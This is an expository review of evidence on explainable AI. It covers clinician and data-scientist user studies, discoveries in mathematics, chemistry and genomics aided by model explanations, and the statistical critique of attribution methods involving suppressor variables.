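According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), user studies typically measure how well people do the task, whether they know when to trust the model, and how much they say they understand and trust it. People can feel better informed and still make the same mistakes. Some studies ask for opinions on things that researchers could measure. For example, a questionnaire quoted in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) asked doctors whether a tool had improved their accuracy in grading spleen injuries.

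Trust is an attitude, and reliance is a behaviour. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, define reliance as *appropriate* if a person follows the model when its estimate is better than their own and ignores it when it is worse. Suppose a fetus is 200 days old and a clinician first estimates 190. If the model estimates 205, staying at 190 is *under-reliance*. If the model estimates 170, moving towards that number is *over-reliance*. More trust is therefore an improvement only if the model's estimates are good enough to justify it.

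To find out what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare people who see the model's prediction and an explanation with people who see only the prediction:

value of the explanation = accuracy with prediction and explanation − accuracy with prediction alone

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses essentially this definition. Comparing explained AI with no AI mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the prediction. In a study described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad saliency map. The prediction and map together raised accuracy by 6 percentage points, but the map added only 0.8 of those points, which was not statistically significant.

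*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) compared the same clinicians' performance with an explained AI and with no AI. Accuracy rose by 10% with the AI, but this analysis included only eight participants, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Even a clear gain would not have shown whether the explanations contributed to it, because this comparison did not include an AI without explanations.

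### What explanations add to accuracy

Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with both that estimate and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of training images, much as a clinician might say that a fetus looks like a 30-week one she has seen before.

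The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimates. It fell further to 14.3 days with the explanations, but this second drop was not significant. Confidence rose slightly, but trust and reliance did not change significantly. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, which could also be due to chance.

With only ten participants, the study could have missed a useful effect. The researchers also used a statistical test that treats the stages as if each had different participants, which usually makes a real change harder to detect. Individual results varied widely, and some clinicians did worse with explanations. Those who later said the explanations had helped were mostly the ones who had improved, but nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand predicted who would benefit.

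The model alone was off by 9.4 days on average, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its answers. They had not trained to estimate age by eye, which makes their reluctance to defer to the model more surprising.

Two melanoma studies had more participants. In the earlier one, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The explanations named signs that dermatologists use, such as black dots near the edge, and marked where the AI had found them. Accuracy, averaged over melanomas and moles, was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 73.2% when the explanation was added. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Yet the explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by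 about 12% and their trust in the AI's decisions by about 18%.

The follow-up is the best evidence among these studies that explanations can improve accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) used a more accurate model, showed only the explanation the model was most confident in, and dropped the trust and confidence ratings. The 76 dermatologists were right 79.9% of the time with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% of the time with an explanation as well, a statistically significant difference. On 16 images, that is about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

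But every dermatologist saw the images first with the AI alone and then with explanations, so some of the gain may come from a second look. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that doctors rarely recognise medical images they have seen before. Their evidence comes from radiology, and a second look might help even someone who doesn't remember the first. Participants in the ultrasound study, the earlier melanoma study and the neurosurgery study also saw the explanations last. If a second look helps, it would have favoured the explanations there too, which makes the lack of a clear benefit more convincing.

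A larger trial avoided the problem by randomly assigning 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see an AI's predictions with or without image-based explanations. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published it in *JAMA* in 2023, and the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes it. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI, and it rose by 2.9 percentage points with an ordinary AI model and by 4.4 points with the same model plus explanations. The uncertainty ranges for these two gains overlap widely.

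| Participants and task | No AI | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation | Gain from explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons, brain scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% | 0.8 points |
| 116 clinicians, melanoma (2024) | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% | 0.9 points |
| 76 dermatologists, melanoma (2025) | Not measured | 79.9% | 82.7% | 2.8 points |
| 457 hospital clinicians, respiratory failure | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% | 1.5 points |
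| 10 clinicians, age of fetus (average error) | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days | 1.4 days |

All five differences favour explanations, so the true effect may well be positive, but it is small. In the four studies that measured performance without AI, the AI's prediction helped more than the explanation did.

### When the model is wrong

To test whether explanations help experts notice a model's mistakes, Jabbour's team also showed each clinician three patients with predictions from a deliberately biased model. Compared with no AI, accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when clinicians saw only the predictions, and by 9.1 points when they also saw explanations. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with explanations lowering accuracy by as much as 2.7 points or raising it by as much as 7.2. The team argues that for explanations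 to help, clinicians have to understand both the explanations and what they are meant to convey.

A persuasive explanation might even do harm by making a wrong answer more convincing, which *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls the "white box paradox". In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians agreed with the AI's wrong diagnoses 63% of the time without explanations and 67.9% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians and found that 88% considered it important for AI to explain a diagnosis, but half trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations. This doesn't show that the explanations caused the misplaced trust. There is stronger evidence that explanations fail to prevent over-reliance than that they cause it.

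Some trials can't detect over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In that test, anything that makes people agree with the AI also makes them more accurate, even if their judgement hasn't improved.

Some results are encouraging. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes a trial in which clinicians who were given explanations were better overall at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. The review also links over-reliance to very reassuring explanations and to time pressure.

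### Data scientists reading SHAP plots

Scientists are more likely to work with a table of SHAP values than with a diagnosis on a screen. Rawal and colleagues found 56 papers in which scientists used explanations to form hypotheses, and 39 of them used SHAP. The closest tests of how well people read such output were done with data scientists.

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a dataset on income, a trained model and a tool for explaining it. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model, a type of interpretable model, with plots of its curves. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. In one, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, which made the predicted chance of a high income jump at exactly 38.

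Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Four people spotted the odd ages. One person who had seen the jump at 38 wrote: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one person noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category. Participants' average confidence that they understood the plots was still 5.6 out of 7.

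The person who accepted the jump at 38 was using the interpretable model, so using such a model doesn't guarantee that people will question what it shows them. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, however, those using the interpretable model read their plots more accurately and with less effort than those using SHAP.

Kaur and colleagues showed some people in the survey nonsensical plots, with the labels rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about it and no less willing to use it. Across all the groups, about two thirds rated the model as ready for use.

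The study shows that experienced users can look at a plot containing evidence of a fault and make up a reason for what they see. Because everyone in both parts of the study had some kind of explanation, we can't conclude that people would have found more problems without one.

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP to explore the passenger list of the *Titanic*. The novices treated SHAP's output as the truth about the data. One recalled a plot as showing that men were more likely to survive than women, when the reverse was true, and then decided that an individual prediction fitted this pattern.

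The experts, by contrast, formed hypotheses first, used SHAP mainly to confirm them, and often ignored it when they couldn't work out how it had calculated its numbers. Several blamed SHAP for oddities that came from the data or the model. Novices answered 80.9% of the questions about the model's output correctly and experts 74.2%, but the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance.

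The experts' caution would protect a scientist from believing a bad plot. It could also lead her to dismiss explanations because they contradict what she expects, and she is most likely to learn something new from those explanations.

### From the clinic to the laboratory

Studies of chemists have mostly measured which explanations they prefer. In *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity* (2021), 15 medicinal chemists answered 24 questions, such as which atoms make a molecule poorly soluble, by choosing between attribution maps without knowing their source. They chose maps from an ordinary network about as often as random ones, but clearly preferred maps from networks trained with extra constraints on their internal activity.

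*Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis* (2025) describes a similar survey of 19 questions, which also included random maps among the options. The chemists favoured the paper's own method, SEAL. Including random maps is good practice because it shows whether experts can tell an explanation from noise. But the chemists' choices measure how plausible a map looks to them, so they would probably not choose a faithful map of a model that had learned bad chemistry.

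Studies of other scientific tools often measure only users' trust. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which settings to try next, for example in an experiment. Every format raised people's trust in the system. Explanations in the form of rules raised the trust score from 56.4 to 59.9, but a trust score can't show whether the suggestions deserved more trust.

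The results of the medical trials apply only partly to scientists, who can usually run another experiment, whereas a clinician often has to settle a case quickly. A misleading explanation may waste a month of a scientist's laboratory work, but she can discover the mistake from the result. This protects her only if she does the experiment, and few of the genomics papers that Zhou and colleagues reviewed included laboratory tests of their interpretations. Experiments also reveal only one kind of mistake. A chemist will find out if an explanation led her to make a useless compound, but probably not if it led her to skip a good one.

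Scientists may also find explanations harder to check than doctors do. A dermatologist who reads that a mole has black dots near its edge can look for them, but a biologist can't tell by looking at a DNA sequence whether a highlighted base matters. Explanations may therefore help scientists less than the medical results suggest, at least before an experiment tests them.

A direct test would give two groups of chemists the same predictions, show attributions to only one group, and let both choose ten compounds to make. If three of the ten worked in the group with predictions alone and four in the group with attributions, the explanations would have added one working compound. The surveys of chemists were much easier to do, but they recorded only which picture the chemists liked.

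### When explanations helped, and what experts ask for

An explanation can improve a decision only if it contains something useful that the person didn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalysed two experiments with this in mind. In one, people had to recognise deceptive texts, which humans find hard, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, they judged whether a text was positive or negative. The explanations added little to what readers could already see, and accuracy barely changed. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, to find out what information they lack.

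The timing of the AI's help may also matter. Kraft and colleagues studied eight professionals who mark brief awakenings in overnight sleep recordings. When they used the AI to check a finished recording, a transparent version improved their detection of individual awakenings by a median of about 30% compared with a black-box version. It also took longer, and most participants preferred to have help from the start.

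This is a large effect from a small study. The transparent version showed the AI's confidence and its threshold for reporting an awakening as well as attributions, so the attributions may not have caused the effect. The study also measured performance against the clinical standard used to train the AI, which favours people who agree with the AI.

It is unclear whether novices or experts benefit more. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of examining moles gained slightly more from explanations. The 2025 study found no such pattern. Kraft and colleagues cite research on X-rays in which only the less experienced readers benefited, and evidence that people rely less on wrong advice when the software makes them think before accepting it.

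Experts say they need more than attribution maps. In *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (2025), users of a Korean rainfall model wanted to know how well it performs in different kinds of rain and how certain its forecasts are, as well as how it produces them. A forecaster who knows that a model usually underestimates heavy rain can correct for that without any attributions. Higgs and colleagues write that forecasters may want to test a model's physical plausibility on particular storms, while people who only act on forecasts are unlikely to look at attribution maps. A farmer may want to know the reason for one forecast, and a government body that sets water policy may want to know how the model behaves in general.

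The physicians surveyed by Wagner and Schlippe preferred a box around the suspicious area together with a written report. The expert data scientists in the *Titanic* study wanted to see how SHAP calculates its values. They also liked tables of counterfactuals and dense plots that let them draw their own conclusions, while the novices preferred simple bar charts.

*MolExplain* (2026) describes a tool designed to help chemists with their next decision. It marks the parts of a molecule that drive a prediction, lets the chemist redraw one of them, and immediately predicts the property of the new molecule. She can then check whether the edit changes the prediction as the explanation suggested, but she still has to make the molecule to find out whether the model is right.

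Others would change how people and models work together. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which uses data from the 2024 melanoma study, proposes that experts make their judgements without seeing the AI's answer, and that a separate step then combines the two. This prevents the AI's wrong answers from influencing the expert's judgement. The approach suits a diagnosis or a forecast, where the expert and the AI each give an answer, but it doesn't help a scientist understand why the model made its prediction.

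## Have explanations led to scientific discoveries?

Explanations have contributed to a few discoveries. In the clearest cases, they showed researchers where to look, the researchers worked out what was there, and a proof or an experiment confirmed it. How much the explanation contributed varies, and sometimes a simpler method might have given the same hint.

### Three numbers that describe a knot

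A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe knots by *invariants*, quantities that stay the same however one bends the loop without cutting it. Some invariants are algebraic, such as the *signature*, a whole number. Others describe the geometry of the space around the knot. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) looked for a connection between the signature and this geometry, since none was known.

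They trained a network to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric invariants. It was right for 78% of the knots it had not seen, against a baseline of 25%, so the geometry clearly contained information about the signature. To find out which invariants mattered, they computed a sensitivity for each:

sensitivity to invariant i = average over all knots of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

Here L is the network's error on a knot. Three numbers stood out, all describing the same parallelogram, which captures the shape of the space close to the knot. They are the length of one side, λ, and the real and imaginary parts of the complex number μ, which describes the other side. A new network given only these three numbers did as well as the first.

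The mathematicians then combined the three numbers into a new quantity, the *natural slope*, which measures how far the parallelogram is from having right angles:

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ × Re(μ) / |μ|²

The slope is roughly twice the signature. For example, one knot with 12 crossings has a slope of −18.6 and a signature of −8. A linear model that used only the slope matched the network's 78% accuracy, so this formula captured what the network had learned from the geometry.

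Their first conjecture was that the gap between the slope and twice the signature is never larger than a constant times the knot's volume, plus another constant. Several large datasets supported it, but it was false. The mathematicians built about 36,000 unusual knots specifically to break it, and some of them did. They repaired the statement with another invariant that had a high sensitivity, the *injectivity radius*, which is small when the space around the knot has a very narrow part. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, proved the new version:

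|2 × signature − slope| < c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

The computer scientist Ernest Davis thinks the network got too much credit. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), he divides the project into 11 steps and finds that only two used machine learning. Those two established that the signature was predictable and that three inputs were enough, but the network did not supply the formula. Davis expects that conventional statistics would have worked too, since there were millions of examples and only a dozen inputs, three of them relevant.

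That is plausible, although Davis argues it from the nature of the problem and did not run such an analysis. A straight-line fit to the raw invariants could have missed the relationship, because the slope involves products and a quotient. A more flexible standard method would probably have found the three inputs. But mathematicians had studied these invariants for decades without noticing the connection, so any method that checked them all at once was useful.

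Davis has fewer objections to the project's second result, which concerns the symmetries of a set of objects. The network received graphs with up to 362,880 points and had to predict the coefficients of a polynomial that belongs to each graph. Davies and colleagues used gradients to mark the most important points and counted the types of connection between them. One type, called extremal reflections, was more common than the researchers had expected, although the network had received no information about types. This finding led them to a way of splitting each graph into two parts, and to a proof that the polynomial can be computed from those parts.

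Each graph can be split in many ways, and the proof shows only that one of them works. Davies and colleagues conjectured that every split works, which, if true, would settle a problem that was then 40 years old. They checked about three million cases and found no exceptions. Davis agrees that ordinary statistics would not have been enough, but points out that people needed deep knowledge of the problem at nearly every stage, including the design of the network.

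Davis also rejects the claim that the network guided anyone's intuition, because it only showed which features seemed to matter. Geordie Williamson, one of the mathematicians on the project, argues in *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) that deep learning helps most with the intuitive parts of the work, such as spotting patterns and guessing where counterexamples might be. Davis and Williamson disagree more about what "intuition" means than about what happened.

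### A fragment shared by new antibiotics

In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2023), Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues tested 39,312 compounds for their effect on the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and their toxicity to human cells. They then trained graph neural networks on the results and used the networks to score about 12 million other compounds.

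For compounds with promising scores, they looked for a *rationale*, a small connected fragment that the networks would also score as active by itself. A molecule has too many fragments to score them all, so they used a tree search that removes a piece from the edge of the molecule, scores what is left, and continues along the most promising branches. Compounds with the same rationale form a possible structural class.

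The team then bought and tested 283 compounds. Those in classes based on rationales were more likely to be active against *S. aureus* than the others. One class also worked against strains that resist common antibiotics, and it reduced infections in mice.

The networks' predictions reduced 12 million compounds to a manageable number, and the rationales grouped the candidates. Researchers did the remaining work in the laboratory, including finding out how the new class kills bacteria. It seems to disrupt the difference in acidity across their membranes. The rationales could not have shown this, since each identifies only a fragment with a high score.

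Researchers can find an antibiotic this way without an explanation. In 2020, Jonathan Stokes, Collins and colleagues used a similar network without rationales to find halicin, which also worked in mice. The rationales were meant to help find a whole class of compounds instead of a single one. A class gives chemists a shared core to keep while they vary the rest of the molecule.

It is less clear whether they needed the network's rationales for this. Chemists routinely group compounds by shared structures and could do the same with a list of high-scoring compounds. Compounds with a rationale succeeded more often, but to show that the explanations caused this, one would have to compare these classes with classes formed by ordinary chemical similarity from compounds with equally high scores.

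### Binding sites on the same side of the helix

Genes have switches made of several short DNA motifs, and biologists have long wondered whether the distances between the motifs matter. Avsec, Weilert and colleagues studied this in *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax* (2021), using a network called BPNet. They measured where four transcription factors bind in mouse stem cells, then trained BPNet to predict the amount of binding at every base of a 1,000-base sequence. The positions it predicted for the binding peaks matched the measurements about as closely as a repeat of the experiment did.

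The researchers scored every base with DeepLIFT and grouped similar high-scoring stretches into 51 patterns. Eighteen were suspiciously long, at more than 40 bases, and most of those overlapped with known repeats in the genome. Many were remnants of retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that have copied themselves to many places.

Older methods look for arrangements of motifs that occur more often than expected, which can give misleading results when DNA has been copied around the genome. If a retrotransposon contains two motifs 30 bases apart, every copy has the same spacing, whether or not the spacing has a function. Avsec and colleagues found that most of the strict spacings in the genome come from such copies. The DeepLIFT scores highlighted only the short parts of each copy that contributed to the predicted binding.

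The researchers also used BPNet to simulate experiments, measuring how the predicted binding changed with the distance between two motifs. The spacing preferences they found were looser than a fixed distance. The most striking was that the transcription factor Nanog tends to bind where motifs are spaced at multiples of about ten bases. DNA makes a full turn roughly every 10.5 bases, so motifs with this spacing lie on the same side of the helix.

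Biologists knew that such periodic spacing sometimes occurs, but they had not suspected it for Nanog. Julia Zeitlinger, who led the work with Anshul Kundaje, said in Scientific Computing World's *Artificial intelligence deciphers genetic instructions* that the result was surprising because the team had not specifically searched for it. The finding is therefore a better example of discovery than an explanation that confirms what users expected.

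The team tested some of BPNet's predictions in living cells by changing single bases with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The edits supported another finding, that cooperation between transcription factors often has a direction, so that one motif helps binding at a second more than the second helps binding at the first. Because changing a base doesn't move a motif, the edits couldn't directly test the effect of spacing, which would require adding or removing bases between motifs.

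*MEPP* also supports the spacing, using a simpler method that correlates the positions of motifs with the strength of binding, without a neural network. Around Nanog motifs, the method showed that the influence of Sox2 motifs rises and falls with a period of about ten bases. The pattern was harder to see in a simple count of motifs. So the spacing is probably real, and BPNet wasn't the only way to find it, although the later researchers already knew there was something to find.

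### Separating an enzyme's habits from biology

An ordinary attribution gives each base one score for its effect on a whole stretch of predicted signal. Suppose a base raises the signal by 3 at one position and lowers it by 3 at another. Its total score is zero, although it has two strong effects. Charles McAnany and colleagues at the Stowers Institute address this in *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* (2026). Their method, PISA, keeps a separate score for every pair of positions:

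Pᵢⱼ = contribution of base i to the predicted signal at base j

In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer objected that McAnany and colleagues' method is just DeepSHAP without the usual final step of adding up the scores. They agreed that the algorithm is trivial but said the idea and its uses in biology are novel.

Explanations were most useful when applied to an artefact of the method for mapping *nucleosomes*, the protein spools that cells wrap their DNA around. Biologists map nucleosomes by cutting the exposed DNA with an enzyme and sequencing the pieces that remain. But the enzyme cuts some sequences more readily than others, so a model trained on these data learns this bias along with the biology.

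PISA can be used to separate a base's effect on nucleosome position from its effect on where the enzyme cuts. A base that affects a nucleosome's position should have the same effect at both ends of the protected piece, about 179 bases apart, while a base that only attracts the enzyme affects the cut only at that spot. The researchers cancelled out the matching effects, treated the remainder as the enzyme's bias, and trained a new model that corrects for it.

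McAnany and colleagues used the new model to look for barriers, places in yeast DNA that resist the movement of nucleosomes. Many contained binding sites for the proteins Abf1 and Reb1. A reviewer called this reasoning circular, because biologists already knew that these proteins hold nucleosomes in place, and any good model of the data has to learn it. In response, they compared the barriers with measured boundaries in the folding of yeast DNA and analysed the barriers' motifs further. A large share of the barriers were marked by runs of the base A, which were hard to identify with earlier methods. These barriers are the more interesting result, though the main evidence for them still comes from the model.

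The team also redesigned the DNA next to one yeast gene, *PHO5*, to move its nucleosomes, and confirmed the change in an experiment. This result supports the model more than the explanation because, as another reviewer observed, the design came from the model's predictions and a search algorithm, and PISA played only a limited role.

### Gradients and genes that scientists turned down

*Central Dogma Transformer II* (Ota, 2026) compares gradients with laboratory results on a larger scale. In the laboratory experiments, scientists had used CRISPRi, which turns down a chosen gene without cutting the DNA, on leukaemia cells and measured how the activity of other genes changed. Ota trained a network to predict these changes from the surrounding DNA and the activity of 2,361 genes in each cell, leaving out all the experiments on five target genes.

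For each of the five, Ota scored every input gene i by its average influence on 100 output genes:

importance of gene i = (1/100) × Σⱼ |∂(predicted change in gene j) / ∂(activity of gene i)|

These scores correlated with the measured effects at 0.76 to 0.86 (0.82 on average). This is less impressive than it looks, because the importance score describes how much gene i influences the predictions for other genes, while the measured effect is how much gene i itself changed. A gene can change a lot without influencing others, just as a thermometer's reading changes when someone turns on the heating but doesn't affect the temperature.

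Ota acknowledges the difference and interprets the correlation as a discovery by the network that strongly responding genes also tend to regulate others. But the correlation could also come from random variation in gene activity. Ota measures the effect on a gene by averaging the size of its change over individual cells, ignoring the sign. A gene whose activity fluctuates randomly, up by 1 in half the cells and down by 1 in the others, gets an effect of 1 even if the experiment did nothing to it. If the network is also more sensitive to genes that vary a lot, the two measures will agree for reasons unrelated to regulation. Repeating the comparison with untreated cells would show how much of the 0.82 correlation remains without any treatment effect.

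Another problem is that Ota chose the 100 output genes by their measured responses in the held-out experiments, so the scores don't measure prediction alone. In a more direct test, Ota set a gene's activity to zero in the input and recorded the predicted changes, but their correlation with the experiments was only about 0.07. Ota's explanation is that this input is too far from the training data. Still, a biologist who wants to know what happens when she turns down a gene would need much the same kind of prediction.

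One of the five genes, *TFRC*, makes a protein that brings iron into cells, and an antibody that blocks this protein is in clinical trials. Ota sorted the 30 most important input genes into ten functional groups and matched five of the groups to reported effects of the antibody, such as anaemia. The sorting came after the trial results, and almost any list of 30 genes would include some with a plausible connection to iron, blood or cell growth. It would be useful to compare the match with that of a random list of 30 genes. Among the other groups, Ota highlights genes involved in the stress response to badly folded proteins. Nobody had yet reported this effect in patients, so it is a real prediction, but for now it is a hypothesis from one cell line.

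### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease in blood

The examples so far rely mostly on scores for a model's inputs. Researchers can also study a model's internal activity, for example with sparse autoencoders. In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente reported a candidate discovery from studying internal activity. Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, analyses *cell-free DNA*, the fragments that dying cells release into the blood. The companies found that Pleiades relied heavily on the lengths of these fragments to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from others. Researchers had not been using fragment length as a marker for the disease.

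This kind of lead is useful because scientists can test it without the model. A laboratory with suitable blood samples can measure whether fragment lengths differ between patients and healthy people, even if the analysis of Pleiades was wrong.

The length of DNA fragments in blood is still only a candidate marker for Alzheimer's, well short of a diagnostic test. Fragment lengths depend partly on how a clinic handles the blood. If a sample stands too long, white blood cells break open and release long pieces of DNA. If patients' samples came from clinics with different routines than those that supplied the healthy people's samples, a model could learn the difference in handling instead of the disease, much as the COVID-19 models learned the markers on X-rays. The marker therefore needs testing on larger groups of people whose samples were all collected in the same way. It should also be tested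 on people with other brain diseases, because a difference from healthy people doesn't show that the marker is specific to Alzheimer's.

### What the successes have in common

In the strongest cases, the explanation pointed to something people could examine without the model. Mathematicians could calculate the slope of any knot, and chemists could buy compounds that contained the fragment. Once they had done so, it hardly mattered whether the explanation had been faithful to the model. If the gradients had highlighted the wrong three invariants, the mathematicians would have lost some time but would not have proved a false theorem.

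The researchers also knew their subject well enough to turn a list of important features into a definite claim. They, not the network, came up with the slope formula and the idea of looking for counterexamples among unusual knots. They tried to disprove their first knot conjecture even though it fitted all the ordinary data.

A handful of successes can't show how often explanations lead to discoveries, because most failures go unreported. If 1,000 teams each use an explanation to choose one hypothesis, and 1% of hypotheses in their field are right, about ten teams will have a discovery to publish even if the explanations are no better than chance. All ten can truthfully report that an explanation led them to it.

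To find out whether explanations help, we would need to know how many leads the teams followed and how often leads chosen in other ways succeed. Researchers seldom report either number. Davis wanted to know how many versions of the input the mathematicians had tried in the second project and how many had helped. A reviewer of PISA asked whether the team had tried other DNA designs in the laboratory besides the one that worked. The antibiotics study comes closest to providing both numbers, because it included tests of compounds with and without rationales. In genomics, even the number of successes is uncertain, because fewer than 3% of the papers that Zhou and colleagues reviewed included laboratory tests of their interpretations.

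Davis points out that the knot theorem became famous because of the AI rather than the mathematics, so everyone involved had a reason to emphasise the AI's part. Davis also warns that AI has a history of impressive results that nobody could repeat on a second problem. BPNet has done better, since *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* describes its use on a different set of transcription factors in a different type of mouse cell. But a method that works again for specialists may still fail for most people who try it, and they are unlikely to write a paper about the failure.

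## Does a faithful explanation of a model show how nature works?

A faithful explanation can give a large score to a feature that has no relationship with what the model predicts. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, base their criticism of the field on examples like the following, in which a model has to predict z from two features:

x₁ = z + d

x₂ = d

The disturbance d is independent of z, so x₂ alone contains no information about z. But subtracting x₂ from x₁ removes the disturbance, so the best predictor is x₁ − x₂, which always equals z. If z = 1 and d = 2, then x₁ is 3, x₂ is 2, and the prediction is 1. With a baseline of zero, input times gradient, integrated gradients, LRP, occlusion and marginal Shapley values all attribute 3 to x₁ and −2 to x₂.

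Statisticians call x₂ a *suppressor variable*. In medicine, z could be a disease, x₁ a blood marker whose normal level differs between men and women, and x₂ the patient's sex. Even if the disease is equally common in both sexes, a model can diagnose it better by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A doctor who sees a large score for sex might wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex.

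The benefit can be large. Suppose z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d is a normal variable with a standard deviation of 2. Guessing z from the sign of x₁ is right 69% of the time, and guessing from x₂ is right 50% of the time, but the two features together always determine z.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives mathematically how many methods behave on a slightly more general version of this problem. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP, permutation importance and counterfactuals all assign importance to the suppressor, as does the deletion test of faithfulness. Conditional Shapley values don't solve the problem either. In the example, they are about 0.82 for x₁ and 0.18 for x₂, because x₂ still improves the prediction once x₁ is known.

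Some methods do give the suppressor a score of zero. The *pattern* method, for instance, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ in the example. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tested this method on artificial 64-pixel images in which some pixels depended on the image's class and others contained only a disturbance. The pattern method separated the two groups almost perfectly when the signal was strong, while LIME and permutation importance did little better than chance (an AUC of about 0.6). The classifiers were linear, which suits the pattern method, so the gap may be smaller for other models.

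Using an interpretable model doesn't prevent the mistake. The model x₁ − x₂ is easy to read, but a reader who doesn't know where the data came from may still take the coefficient of −1 on x₂ as evidence that x₂ is related to z.

### Is the attribution wrong?

The usual reply is that the −2 correctly describes the model. The model uses x₂, and raising x₂ from 2 to 3 lowers the prediction from 1 to 0.

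Haufe and colleagues question what "using a feature" means here. If the disturbance itself rises from 2 to 3, both features rise by one and the prediction stays at 1. The attribution therefore describes the effect of editing one number in a patient's file, which is different from the effect of a change in the patient.

Both sides are right about the example, but they are answering different questions:

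| Question | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Does the prediction change if only this input changes? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the feature, by itself, related to z? | Yes | No |
| Does the feature improve a prediction that already uses the other one? | Yes | Yes |
| Would changing the feature in the real world change z? | No | No |

(The last answer is "no" even for x₁ because changing the level of a blood marker doesn't change whether the patient has the disease.)

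Haufe and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it is related to the target by itself. They consider this necessary for checking models, making discoveries and choosing interventions. But the rule would exclude features that matter only in combination. Suppose two genes independently take the value +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a trait is their product. Neither gene alone helps predict the trait, but together they determine it completely. Haufe and colleagues mention complex interactions between genes as something scientists hope to find with XAI, yet their rule would discard this one. Wilming and colleagues leave interactions to future work.

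Their broader demand is easier to accept. They want researchers to find out what users need to know, state it as a formal problem, and only then design a method, analyse it mathematically and test it on data with known answers. They argue that researchers often start with an algorithm instead and take "importance" to mean whatever it computes. With a formal definition, a doctor could tell whether an importance score for a patient's sex describes the model or the disease, though someone would still have to decide which question to ask.

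### What a model can reveal about the data

Freiesleben and colleagues offer a way to do this for questions about the data. They start with the question and then look for a calculation on the model that answers it. Their reasoning relies on a standard result in statistics. If training minimises the squared error, the best possible model returns the average outcome for cases with the same features:

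best model(x) = average of y among all cases with features x

A trained model approximates this average, so some facts about the data can be recovered from it. (Training with the absolute error would give the median instead.) The researcher who studies school grades wants to know the average mathematics grade of students with a given Portuguese grade. Her neural network uses many other features as well, so she averages its predictions over the students who actually have that Portuguese grade:

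answer for grade g = average prediction among students with Portuguese grade g

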